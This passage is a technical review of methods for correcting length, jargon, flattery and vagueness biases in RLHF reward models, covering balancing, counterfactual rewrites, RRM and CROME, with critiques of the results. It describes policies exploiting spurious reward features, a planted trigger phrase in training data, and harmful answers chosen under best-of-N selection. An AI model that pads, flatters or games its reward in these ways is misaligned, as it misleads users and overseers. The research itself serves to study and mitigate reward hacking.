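Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy's answers became shorter than before PPO, and the judges still preferred them to the longer ones. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but it left the reward model barely better than guessing. Accuracy should have fallen somewhat, because the test labels favour longer answers too. But always picking the longer answer gets only 55.7% of those labels right, so the reward model had probably learned little about quality that it could use without length.

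On RLCD the correlation with length barely weakened, perhaps because the reward model gave higher scores to detail or enthusiasm and longer answers contained more of both. It may not have rewarded padding itself, although the policy's answers did grow from 59 to 82 tokens.

To find an explanation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of each training pair over several passes through the data. Most margins stayed close to zero, but where they were large, the model usually favoured the longer answer, even when the shorter one was labelled as better. The model may therefore get much of what it learns from a small set of easy pairs, and balance across the whole dataset reveals little about those pairs.

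Augmentation lowered the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. It wasn't aimed at length, but rejected answers are shorter on average, so making them the winners of the new pairs reverses the usual difference. Adding 25% more pairs of this kind reduces the average length difference between winner and loser to $(1 - 0.25)/1.25 = 60\%$ of its old value. However, the RLCD policy trained on this reward model wrote longer answers than before (112 tokens against 94), so a weaker correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter answers from the policy.

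A win rate above 50% also doesn't show that a reward model has learned to recognise quality. In another experiment, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward, and on the other two datasets it did slightly better than the learned reward. The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT.

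### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

Balancing, like reweighting, can only use comparisons that the dataset already contains. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to write the missing comparisons. One set of rewrites keeps an answer's content and changes its length, for example by adding or deleting filler sentences. The other keeps the length and changes the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

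The researchers started with a public collection of preference pairs and kept those in which the longer answer was preferred. To compare lengths, they sorted answers into five bins, from very short to very long, and treated answers in the same bin as equally long.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs in the original collection | 699,000 |
| Pairs in which the winner was longer by one to three bins | 225,358 |
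| Pairs sampled for rewriting | 50,000 |
| Rewrites with the same content and a new length | 474,000 |
| Rewrites with the same length and new content | 471,000 |
| Rewrites left after a check on content | 939,000 |
| Original pairs diagnosed as length-biased | 23,651 |
| Final training pairs | 412,286 |

A small classifier checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as instructed, and rejected fewer than 1%. This is a weak test because the classifier had learned from the rewrites themselves, which were labelled as equivalent if the instruction was to preserve content and as different otherwise. It can catch a rewrite that is unusual for its instruction, but not a mistake that the rewriter makes regularly.

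The diagnosis uses a reference reward model, whose scores replace the original labels. Suppose it prefers the longer answer A to the shorter answer B. Kim and colleagues compare B with several versions of A cut to B's length, and A with several versions of B stretched to A's length. The flip ratio is the share of these comparisons in which the preference reverses:

$$F(A,B) = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the preference reverses}}{\text{all comparisons with rewritten versions}}$$

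A pair counts as length-biased if its flip ratio is above 0.5. In the running example, the toy reward model gives the padded false answer about bread 4.2 and the short correct one 2.8. Cutting the padding from the false answer lowers its score to 1.8, and padding the correct answer raises its score to 5.2. Either edit alone reverses the preference, so the flip ratio is 1. If the padded answer is correct and the short one false, neither edit reverses the preference and the ratio is 0. In the real data, 47% of the pairs were length-biased.

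For each diagnosed pair, they keep the comparisons that flipped and label them according to the flip. In the example, the short correct answer now beats the short false one. They also add pairs in which an original answer beats a rewrite of equal length with altered content. There were 198,778 pairs of the first kind and 213,699 of the second, for a total of 412,286 after removing duplicates.

The relabelling works in the example because the toy model ranks responses correctly by quality once their lengths match. But matching lengths removes only the length bias from the label. If a real reference model also favours flattery, a flattering B may beat the shortened A for that reason, and the new label will then reward flattery. The paper identifies its reference model only as OpenLLaMA-3B, which is also its name for the base language model without preference training. If the reference model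 is that base model, there is little reason to trust its quality rankings, even between responses of equal length.

Some of the content labels are also doubtful. The original answer is always labeled the better one, on the assumption that changing its content made it worse, but one of the rewriting instructions asks for elaboration. In a published example, the rewrite of an answer about a musician adds the names of two hit songs, and this more informative version would be labeled the worse one in training.

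The final dataset also has no pairs in which the two answers differ much in length. In a linear reward model, training on a pair with no length difference doesn't change the length weight. Training a new model on such pairs can keep it from learning a length preference, but they don't directly reduce one that a model already has. A pair whose answers differ in length but are labeled a tie would directly reduce that preference.

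### Did the corrected model learn to judge quality?

Kim and colleagues trained one reward model from the base OpenLLaMA-3B and retrained another that already had a strong length preference. They then used each to train a policy with PPO. For comparison, they rebuilt ODIN, a method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

RewardBench-1 consists of answer pairs, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Length-controlled accuracy uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and covers only pairs in which the preferred answer was at least two length bins shorter. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compared the policy's answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. The length-controlled win rates use a regression to adjust for differences in length.

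| Reward model | RewardBench-1 | Length-controlled accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.6% | 24.9% | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| New pairs, from the base model | 48.6% | 50.8% | 36.06% | 30.69% | 1,072 |
| New pairs, from the baseline | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

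The policy's answers became much shorter, and its length-controlled win rate nearly doubled. But the reward model's length-controlled accuracy rose only from 24.9% to 49.3%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would get 100% on those pairs, so the test can detect a preference for longer answers, but a high score doesn't show that the model judges quality well.

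The RewardBench-1 results don't confirm it either. The baseline scored 71.8% on ordinary chat and 33.4% on safety, while the retrained model scored between 49% and 53% in all four categories. Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced, but random guessing would also score about 50% in each category.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The retrained model averaged 27.6%. The paper reports a baseline average of 25.0%, but the baseline's five category scores in the same table average 29.3%, so the retrained model probably did worse overall. The best evidence that the retrained model learned something about quality is its factuality score, which rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. Its mathematics score fell from 35.0% to 24.4%.

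A third version suggests how the length preference disappeared. Kim and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole baseline, and length-controlled accuracy stayed at 24.8%. The pairs may therefore have removed the preference only when training could overwrite most of what the model had learned, which fits the absence of length differences in the data.

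The length-controlled win rate rose by 18.2 points but the raw win rate by only 4.1, so about 14 points of the gain reflect credit for shorter answers. Keeping the raw win rate from falling while nearly halving the length is still useful. Shorter answers alone don't explain this, since the ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and won far less often, although it was also trained with a different PPO implementation. The new pairs clearly removed the reward for length, but there is little evidence that they taught the model to judge quality.

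### Five features and how much people like them

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* extends the approach to length, structure (lists and numbered points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague answer here touches on many aspects of a question without saying anything specific about them. The team first measured how four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, responded to each feature. They produced pairs with Reber and colleagues' double rewriting and collected three human judgements on each pair.

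They report the miscalibration rate from the previous section and a second measure, skew. For pair $i$, let $\Delta r_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most raters prefer the version with more of it and 0 if they don't. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta r_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta r_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

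Skew is how often the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher. The target is the human raters' rate, not zero or 50%. Raters chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. Miscalibration, which is how often the model and the raters disagree, is at least as large as the gap between their rates. It can be much larger, because a model may score the longer answer higher as often as raters choose it, but in different pairs.

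For jargon, raters chose the more technical version in 20.9% of pairs, and the models chose it in 47.5%. If the models had chosen it at random at that rate, they would have disagreed with raters in 48.5% of pairs. They disagreed in more than 50%, so their choices about jargon had no useful relation to what people wanted.

Part of the preference probably came from the Skywork preference dataset, which was used to train all four models. In a sample of this data, when only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human labels but +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

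The corrective pairs start from Skywork pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the rejected answer, and the chosen answer remains the winner. In the running example, the short correct answer now beats a padded version of the false one, a comparison the toy reward model gets wrong.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the raters' skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores stayed about the same. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

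| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average improvement came entirely from vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people about when a longer answer was better barely improved. For sycophancy and structure, miscalibration rose slightly, within the margin of error.

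After correction, the models still disagreed with the human majority on about a third of pairs. Some of that disagreement can't be removed, because the raters disagreed among themselves. Among pairs where a majority preferred one version, the published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs but only about 16% of the length pairs. Three other raters might well have reversed many of the length judgments, so no reward model can reliably match them.

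The evaluation covers only single questions in English and tests only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. The paper acknowledges that RewardBench is a coarse guide to how useful the reward model would be for training a policy.

### Labelling the pair a tie or reversing the preference

To correct a length preference, developers can label an answer and its padded copy a tie, as Moya and colleagues do, or always label the padded copy worse. They can also pad the answer in a pair that was already worse, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

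The linear reward model from the section on tied pairs makes it possible to compare them. Its original data gave quality a weight of 1.0 and length a weight of 0.8. Suppose the answers in each added pair differ by 2 units of length, and in the third design also by 1 unit of quality. The formula for $w_\ell$ then gives these length weights:

| Share of added pairs in the training set | Padded copy ties | Padded copy loses | Padded weaker answer loses |
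|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.27 | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.09 | −0.80 | −0.15 |

Labelling the padded copy worse reduces the reward for length fastest, but it soon overshoots and makes the model reward shorter answers. When 20% of the pairs are of this kind, cutting 3 units of length raises a policy's reward by 1.2, more than it could gain from 1 unit of quality. Padding a weaker answer has an effect between those of labelling the padded copy worse and labelling it a tie, because the difference in quality already explains much of why the weaker answer loses. It also raises the quality weight to 1.37 at a 20% share, while the other two designs leave it at 1.0.

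The third design depends on the original label. If the rejected answer was actually the better one, adding a fault to it creates a pair whose label correctly penalizes the fault but still prefers the worse answer. Labeling a pair as a tie requires confidence that the edit did not damage the answer. When an edit is likely to do damage, as adding vagueness is, a strict preference is the safer label. But if people only sometimes like the feature, a strict preference will teach the model to dislike it everywhere.

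When two responses differ only in padding, there is a case for labeling the shorter one slightly better rather than tied, since padding wastes the reader's time. In the edited pairs, raters chose the shorter version about two times in three. Developers could include ties and strict preferences in roughly the proportions that raters choose them.

### How much original data to keep, and how many features to correct

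The shares in the table apply when the original data stay in the training set. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instead fine-tunes already trained reward models, using only the corrective pairs for length, vagueness and sycophancy. For structure and jargon, it mixes 750 corrective pairs with 250 pairs from Chatbot Arena, in which the feature occurs about as often as in the original data.

Without the original data, nothing keeps the length weight at a sensible value. If training starts from the toy weights and uses only pairs in which the winner is 1 unit better and 2 units shorter, each step lowers the length weight twice as much as it raises the quality weight. The margin starts at −0.6 and reaches the target of 2 when the quality weight is 1.52 and the length weight is −0.24. The model now penalises length instead of rewarding it, although every label was correct. The Bradley-Terry loss has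 no target margin and would keep changing the weights in the same direction, so the size of the overshoot depends on when training stops.

Neither paper varies the proportion of original data while holding everything else fixed, so neither establishes what ratio to use. The calculation suggests starting with a small share of new pairs, perhaps 10%, and raising it while measuring skew. Kim and colleagues instead used more than 400,000 new pairs and none of the old labels, and their reward model performed close to chance.

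Correcting several features together seems to cause little loss in performance. In a joint run with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, jargon skew from 47.5% to about 23%, and vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, not far from the reductions in the separate runs, and RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. Length skew remained 11.5 points above the raters' rate.

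A joint correction should include only features that the reward model overvalues. Before correction, the models' preference for structured answers matched that of the raters, and they favored sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. Neither average justified lowering the preference, and lowering it for structure moved it away from the raters' preference. On other data, the right correction may even be to raise the preference for a feature. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless.

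### Signs of over-correction

A reward model skew below the raters' own is the easiest sign to measure, but it is ambiguous for flattery. Raters chose the more agreeable version about half the time, possibly because they enjoy flattery and not because it makes an answer better. They were also reading replies to someone else's opinion. Developers may reasonably want a model that rewards flattery less than raters do, but then they need another standard, such as whether the answer still corrects a user's false claim.

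The main danger in correcting for length is that the reward model will penalise needed detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide what language-model judges reward into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. Only information mass depends on length, and they found that length affects the judges' preferences through it. If the same holds for a reward model, a crude penalty on length will also reduce the reward for informative answers.

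Developers can test for this by deleting content from answers instead of adding padding. Removing two necessary steps from instructions for replacing brake pads should lower the score, while removing only a sentence that repeats an earlier step should leave it about the same. A reward model that raises the score in both cases has learned to reward short answers, and one that hardly responds to either change may have become insensitive to missing content. Averages can hide the problem if most test questions need only a sentence or two, so the test should include prompts that call for long answers.

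Prompts that ask for a particular length are another useful test. A reward model that has learned to ignore or penalize length could give a high score to a 100-word answer when the user requested a 500-word essay. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned language models already struggle to follow explicit length instructions. It therefore trains the reward model to separate content preferences from length requirements, so that the model can reward the right length when the user specifies one and disregard length otherwise.

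## Building pairs when the misleading features are not known

Every corrective pair in the previous section targeted a known feature, such as length or jargon. A reward model can also learn to reward features that nobody has thought to check for, such as a stock opening phrase. RRM works around this by pairing existing answers with prompts they were not written for, and CROME does so by using a language model to edit the qualities that should matter. RewardExplainer trains a language model to describe what a particular reward model rewards, and developers then write pairs to counter the suspicious items.

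### Moving answers to other prompts

An answer has the same length under any prompt, but it is relevant only to some. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, build their method on this difference. They draw it as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

$$(\text{prompt},\ \text{answers}) \to S \to C, \qquad (\text{answers}) \to A \overset{?}{\to} C$$

The preference label is $C$. The contextual signal $S$ is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. The artifact $A$ is anything that depends only on the answers, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase. A reward model should behave as if $A$ had no direct effect on $C$.

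We cannot always tell from ordinary preference data whether that arrow exists. If every answer that is 1 unit better is also 2 units longer, a weight of 1.0 on quality gives the same margins as a weight of 0.5 on length, and collecting more such data will not distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues therefore add pairs in which one or both answers were written for a different prompt. They keep the original label when both answers were written for the prompt, prefer the matching answer when only one was, and label the pair a tie when neither was.

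Suppose a dataset has two prompts, one asking why bread dough rises and one asking why the sky is blue. For each prompt, raters preferred a padded correct answer to a short false one. Under the bread prompt, the rules give these pairs:

| First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bread, padded and correct | Bread, short and false | First wins (original label) |
| Bread, padded and correct | Sky, padded and correct | First wins |
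| Bread, padded and correct | Sky, short and false | First wins |
| Bread, short and false | Sky, padded and correct | First wins |
| Bread, short and false | Sky, short and false | First wins |
| Sky, padded and correct | Sky, short and false | Tie |

The sky prompt gives another six, so two original pairs become twelve. For each prompt, RRM draws on two other prompts, which makes 15 pairs: the original, eight in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one, and six ties.

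In the original pair the winner is longer, but in the fourth row it is shorter. Over the whole dataset the length differences in the new pairs cancel, because each answer is the relevant winner in four of them and the irrelevant loser in four others. If all 15 pairs stayed in the training set, the average length difference between winner and loser would fall to a fifteenth of its old value. The same holds for emojis, bold type and anything else that travels with an answer, whether or not anyone has named it. (Singhal and colleagues had already used the pairs in which a rejected answer beats an answer to another prompt.)

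The rules rely on a rejected answer being at least acceptable, which is usually true of text that a language model wrote for that prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that this can fail for safety, because a rejected answer may contain dangerous instructions and the rules would still make it the winner over any answer written for another prompt. The rules would also label a safe and an unsafe answer a tie under a prompt that neither was written for, although people may want the safe one to win under every prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work use a separate safety model to remove such pairs.

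Most of the new pairs are also too easy to teach a reward model anything. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label (0.5 for a tie). This meant keeping a pair with a relevant winner only if the model gave that winner a probability of 80% or less, and a tie only if the model gave one of the answers 70% or more. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million candidates passed. For ties, the filter resembles a later proposal by Moya and colleagues to keep those with the largest margins.

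### What the shuffled pairs achieved

The reward models in these experiments are pairwise, meaning they read the prompt and both answers together and output the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each answer separately. On RewardBench, the shuffled pairs raised the average accuracy of a model built on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code suffer less from artifacts, which would explain why reasoning did not improve but not why it got worse.

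They then used the reward models to choose answers and to train policies. To train the policies, they generated five answers to each prompt with Gemma-2-9b-it, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on that pair. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Use of the reward model | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length in characters |
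|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | Original | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Original | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | Original, with ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

Answers became much shorter while the raw win rate rose, so the improvement does not come only from credit for brevity. ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model, produced even shorter answers, but its raw win rate fell. Surprisingly, leaving out the ties made almost no difference (last row). On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, the policy without ties scored slightly higher (8.44 out of 10, compared with 8.31 with ties and 7.27 for the original pairs). Nearly all of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one.

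Liu and colleagues planted an artifact to test whether the method handles unknown features, since length is a known one. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers and trained an ordinary and a robust reward model on the result. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of newly sampled answers and used each model to select the best of 8 or of 64. The robust model selected answers with the phrase less often. A second test with an emoji gave the same result. In both tests, the procedure for building the pairs used no information about the planted artifact.

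### Editing quality instead of style

Shuffled pairs contrast an answer on the right subject with one on the wrong subject. They add no training signal for detecting an error such as "monoxide" in place of "dioxide". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, presents a method called CROME that adds pairs whose answers differ in one aspect of quality.

First, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) reads a prompt with its answers and names five attributes that should decide which is better. It then rewrites the answers one attribute at a time, upgrading rejected answers and degrading preferred ones. An upgraded answer is labelled better than its original, and a degraded answer is labelled worse. In the running example, changing "dioxide" to "monoxide" degrades the answer's accuracy.

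So nobody has to list the spurious features, but the language model does have to list the good ones. For a request to put two causes of global warming in a table, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is reasonable there because the user asked for a table. If the model also listed format for a question about bread, the edits would train the reward model to favor formatting even when the user hadn't asked for it.

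The paper acknowledges that edits to an answer's quality can also change its style. A more complete explanation is usually longer, so training on an upgrade in completeness also rewards length. To counter this, CROME places the two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Under a question about the sky, a complete and an incomplete explanation of bread are equally useless, so only length and other matters of style could favor one over the other. CROME does the same with the original preference pairs. These ties reuse existing text, so no rewriter has to change an answer's style while leaving its content alone.

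The training data started as about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The edits added roughly ten times that number, and the ties added about as many pairs as the original set. A filter like RRM's then discarded pairs on which an ordinary reward model was already within 0.2 of the label, leaving a training set about 3.5 times the original size. Like choosing ties by their margins, this favours bad edits. When an upgrade has made the answer worse, a sound reward model's prediction will be far from the label, so the filter keeps the pair. CROME therefore needs its separate quality checks, but the paper's example, automated fluency scoring, would not detect a fluent mistake.

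The loss adds the tie loss from the section on tied pairs, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}$, to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{original, edited}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}(\Delta)$$

$\Delta$ is the margin of each pair, and the experiments use $\lambda = 1$. The first version of the paper has a minus sign in front of $\lambda$, which must be a typo because it would reward the model for scoring tied answers further apart.

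### How CROME compares with RRM

The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The CROME team trained all of them on UltraFeedback, so the figures for RRM differ from those of Liu and colleagues. The Bradley-Terry models score each answer separately.

| Type of model | Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
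|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Pairwise | CROME | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |
| Bradley-Terry | Plain | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Bradley-Terry | CROME | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

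CROME has the best average in both formats, and its largest advantage is on safety. On Chat Hard, the Bradley-Terry version of RRM scores 3.3 points higher than CROME's. RRM also scores higher on Chat Hard in both formats when the reward model is built on Qwen2.5-7B, so RRM, the cheaper method, is about as good for difficult chat comparisons.

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, all three pairwise models scored between 74.0% and 75.2%, with CROME the lowest. CROME's benefit appears only on data from other sources. This would make sense if the UltraFeedback labels share the biases that CROME removes, because a model that ignores those biases would score slightly lower on those labels.

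Part of CROME's advantage probably comes from information that Gemini adds. When Gemini degrades an answer's accuracy, it supplies a new fact about which statement is false, whereas RRM only rearranges existing text. The team repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. CROME's pairwise average was then 85.15%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The team takes this result as a sign that CROME's strength lies in its causal method, but it also suggests that about half of the advantage depends on the editor.

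In the best-of-N test, Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote answers to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick 44.79% of the time and the plain model's 21.88%, and rated the rest as ties. The result against RRM was almost the same (45.46% to 22.01%), which suggests that RRM's picks were hardly better than the plain model's. Liu and colleagues had found a clear gain for RRM under best-of-64, but with a training set more than ten times as large. The CROME win rates are not adjusted for length, so any GPT-4 bias toward long answers could affect them in either direction.

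A test with harmful requests is less encouraging. The table gives the share of these requests for which the selected answer complied.

| Answers to choose from | Plain | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

All three reward models chose harmful answers more often when they had more answers to choose from. The rise was slower for CROME, so its advantage grew with the number of answers, which is the result the paper emphasises. Refusal rates on harmless requests were similar for all three, at about 6% with 32 answers.

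### What the theorem assumes

The paper also offers a proof that edits to core attributes are enough to recover the true reward, however many spurious features there are. It assumes that every attribute is either present or absent and that the true reward depends only on core attributes, singly and in pairs, with few nonzero weights. The learned reward may use spurious attributes too, again singly and in pairs. Each edit is perfect: it flips one core attribute, and no spurious attribute changes as a result. Among all weights that fit the edited pairs, training picks those with the smallest total size. The error in the weights is then at most about

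$$\lVert \theta_{\text{rest}} \rVert_1 \left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+s)}{m}}\right)$$

up to constants, where $k$ is the number of core attributes, $s$ the number of spurious ones and $m$ the number of edited pairs. $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ holds the true weights outside the largest few. Because $s$ appears only inside a logarithm, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious attributes with five core ones raises the second term by just 40%.

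The proof depends on the assumption that spurious attributes stay fixed when quality changes. If they do, length never differs within an edited pair, and the smallest length weight that fits such pairs is zero. But the paper says elsewhere that changing quality also changes some stylistic features, and it introduced the irrelevant-question ties for that reason. The theorem covers neither those ties nor the original preference pairs, which remain in the training set and continue to increase the length weight. It gives a reason to expect targeted edits to be efficient when they leave spurious attributes unchanged, but it does not guarantee anything about CROME's actual training.

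### A gap in irrelevant-question ties

A reward model can satisfy every irrelevant-question tie and still overpay for length. Let relevance be 1 for an answer on the right subject and 0 for any other, and take this reward:

$$r = \text{relevance} \times (\text{quality} + 0.8 \times \text{length})$$

Under a question about the sky, every answer about bread scores 0, so each tie has a margin of zero and doesn't change the weights. Under the question about bread, the original answer scores 2.8 and the padded one 5.2, as in the toy model, so a policy still gains 2.4 from padding. The other new pairs don't expose the fault either. A relevant answer scores above 0 and so beats an irrelevant one whatever their lengths, and the model ranks upgrades and degradations correctly because quality has a positive weight.

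The CROME paper comes close to describing this outcome as the goal. It explains that if a reward model has learned to reward bullet points, training on the ties teaches it to do so "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". But a policy in training nearly always writes relevant answers, and those are the answers it would add bullet points to.

Suppose length has two weights, $b$ for length under any prompt and $a$ for length in relevant answers only. In ordinary preference pairs both answers are relevant, so the data determine only the sum $a + b$. The ties affect only $b$. Suppose also that the model starts with $b = 0.8$ and $a = 0$, the ordinary pairs pull the sum towards 0.8, and the ties pull $b$ towards 0 equally hard. With small training steps, the reward for length in relevant answers first drops to 0.58, then rises back to 0.8 as $a$ replaces $b$. A short training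 run could therefore show an improvement that a longer one would undo.

This calculation shows what the ties allow, but not what a large network learns from them. Networks often do not separate features this cleanly, so what they learn about length under the wrong prompt may carry over to the right one. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that some of it does. Their pairs have the same gap, yet best-of-64 answers were 41% shorter, and the robust model favored the planted phrase less when all the answers were relevant. But the policy's answers were just as short without the ties, so the carry-over seems to come from the pairs with a relevant winner.

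The evidence for CROME comes from an ablation that varied the ties but kept the upgrades and degradations. One version had no ties, and the others used irrelevant-question ties, ties between an answer and its paraphrase, content-matched ties, or an equal mix of irrelevant-question and content-matched ties. Every version with ties beat the one without on average, both on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench pairs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Irrelevant-question ties therefore help even when the answers being compared are relevant.

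It is harder to tell how much irrelevant-question ties help with length. With these ties, the pairwise CROME model reached 72.7% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the plain model. But many of the changes in that test, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and both answers, affect the two answers alike, so a reward model could pass those and still score the longer answer higher. Padding one relevant answer and comparing its score before and after would be a more direct test.

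Content-matched ties can close the gap in principle. A language model makes one by rewriting the rejected answer with the preferred answer's content but keeping the rejected answer's style. If the rejected answer about bread is padded and false, the rewrite is padded and correct, and it ties with the short correct answer. Both answers are relevant, so the reward above gives them a margin of 2.4, and training pushes the length weight down.

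These content-matched ties require clean rewrites, which are hard to produce and which irrelevant-question ties do not need. The paper finds that the content does not match perfectly and that some of the style changes along with it, so the ties cannot teach the model to ignore those style differences. In the ablation, content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, irrelevant-question ties did best on RewardBench, and an equal mix did best on neither. Since the gap concerns relevant answers that differ in style, the reWordBench result is a reason to include at least some content-matched ties, provided someone checks the rewrites.

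### Finding out what a reward model rewards

RRM and CROME build their pairs with little regard to the faults of any particular reward model, which affect only the filtering step. *RewardExplainer*, a preprint from September 2026, starts with a trained reward model and looks for its faults. The explainer is a small language model that reads a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher. It then gives possible reasons for the higher score, each in one sentence, such as that the answer uses bullet points for clarity.

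The explainer is first trained to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. It then generates several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and another model tests them by editing the answers. For example, if the explanation is that bullet points earned the higher score, adding them to the lower-scored answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scored answer should lower it. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples for DPO, and others from the same pair become the rejected ones.

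The table gives results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. In the first test, a language-model judge reads an explanation and both answers, then predicts which answer the reward model preferred. The second column is the share of explanations that pass both edits.

| Source of the explanations | Judge picks the right answer | Both edits change the score as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 74.5% | 21.1% |
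| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-4B), first stage only | 73.6% | 32.3% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-4B), both stages | 91.6% | 48.4% |

The second stage clearly helps, but even with it, only 38% to 48% of explanations pass both edits across three reward models and three sizes of explainer. The gap between the columns shows that an explanation can correctly describe how the better-scored answer differs from the other without naming what raised the score.

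The edit test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. An edit that moved the score up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time.

To find suspect features, the researchers took 50 preference pairs for each reward model. They kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human label and both edits had worked. GPT-5.5 then merged what remained and removed explanations that did not look like biases. For RM-Mistral-7B this left six features:

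| Feature | What it adds to an answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | The same content again in other words |
| Polished prestige style | More formal or technical wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Details from the user's own question, repeated back |
| Scope broadening | Related uses or topics that the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Firmer or more urgent wording |
| Quantified uncertainty | Precise ranges or confidence levels |

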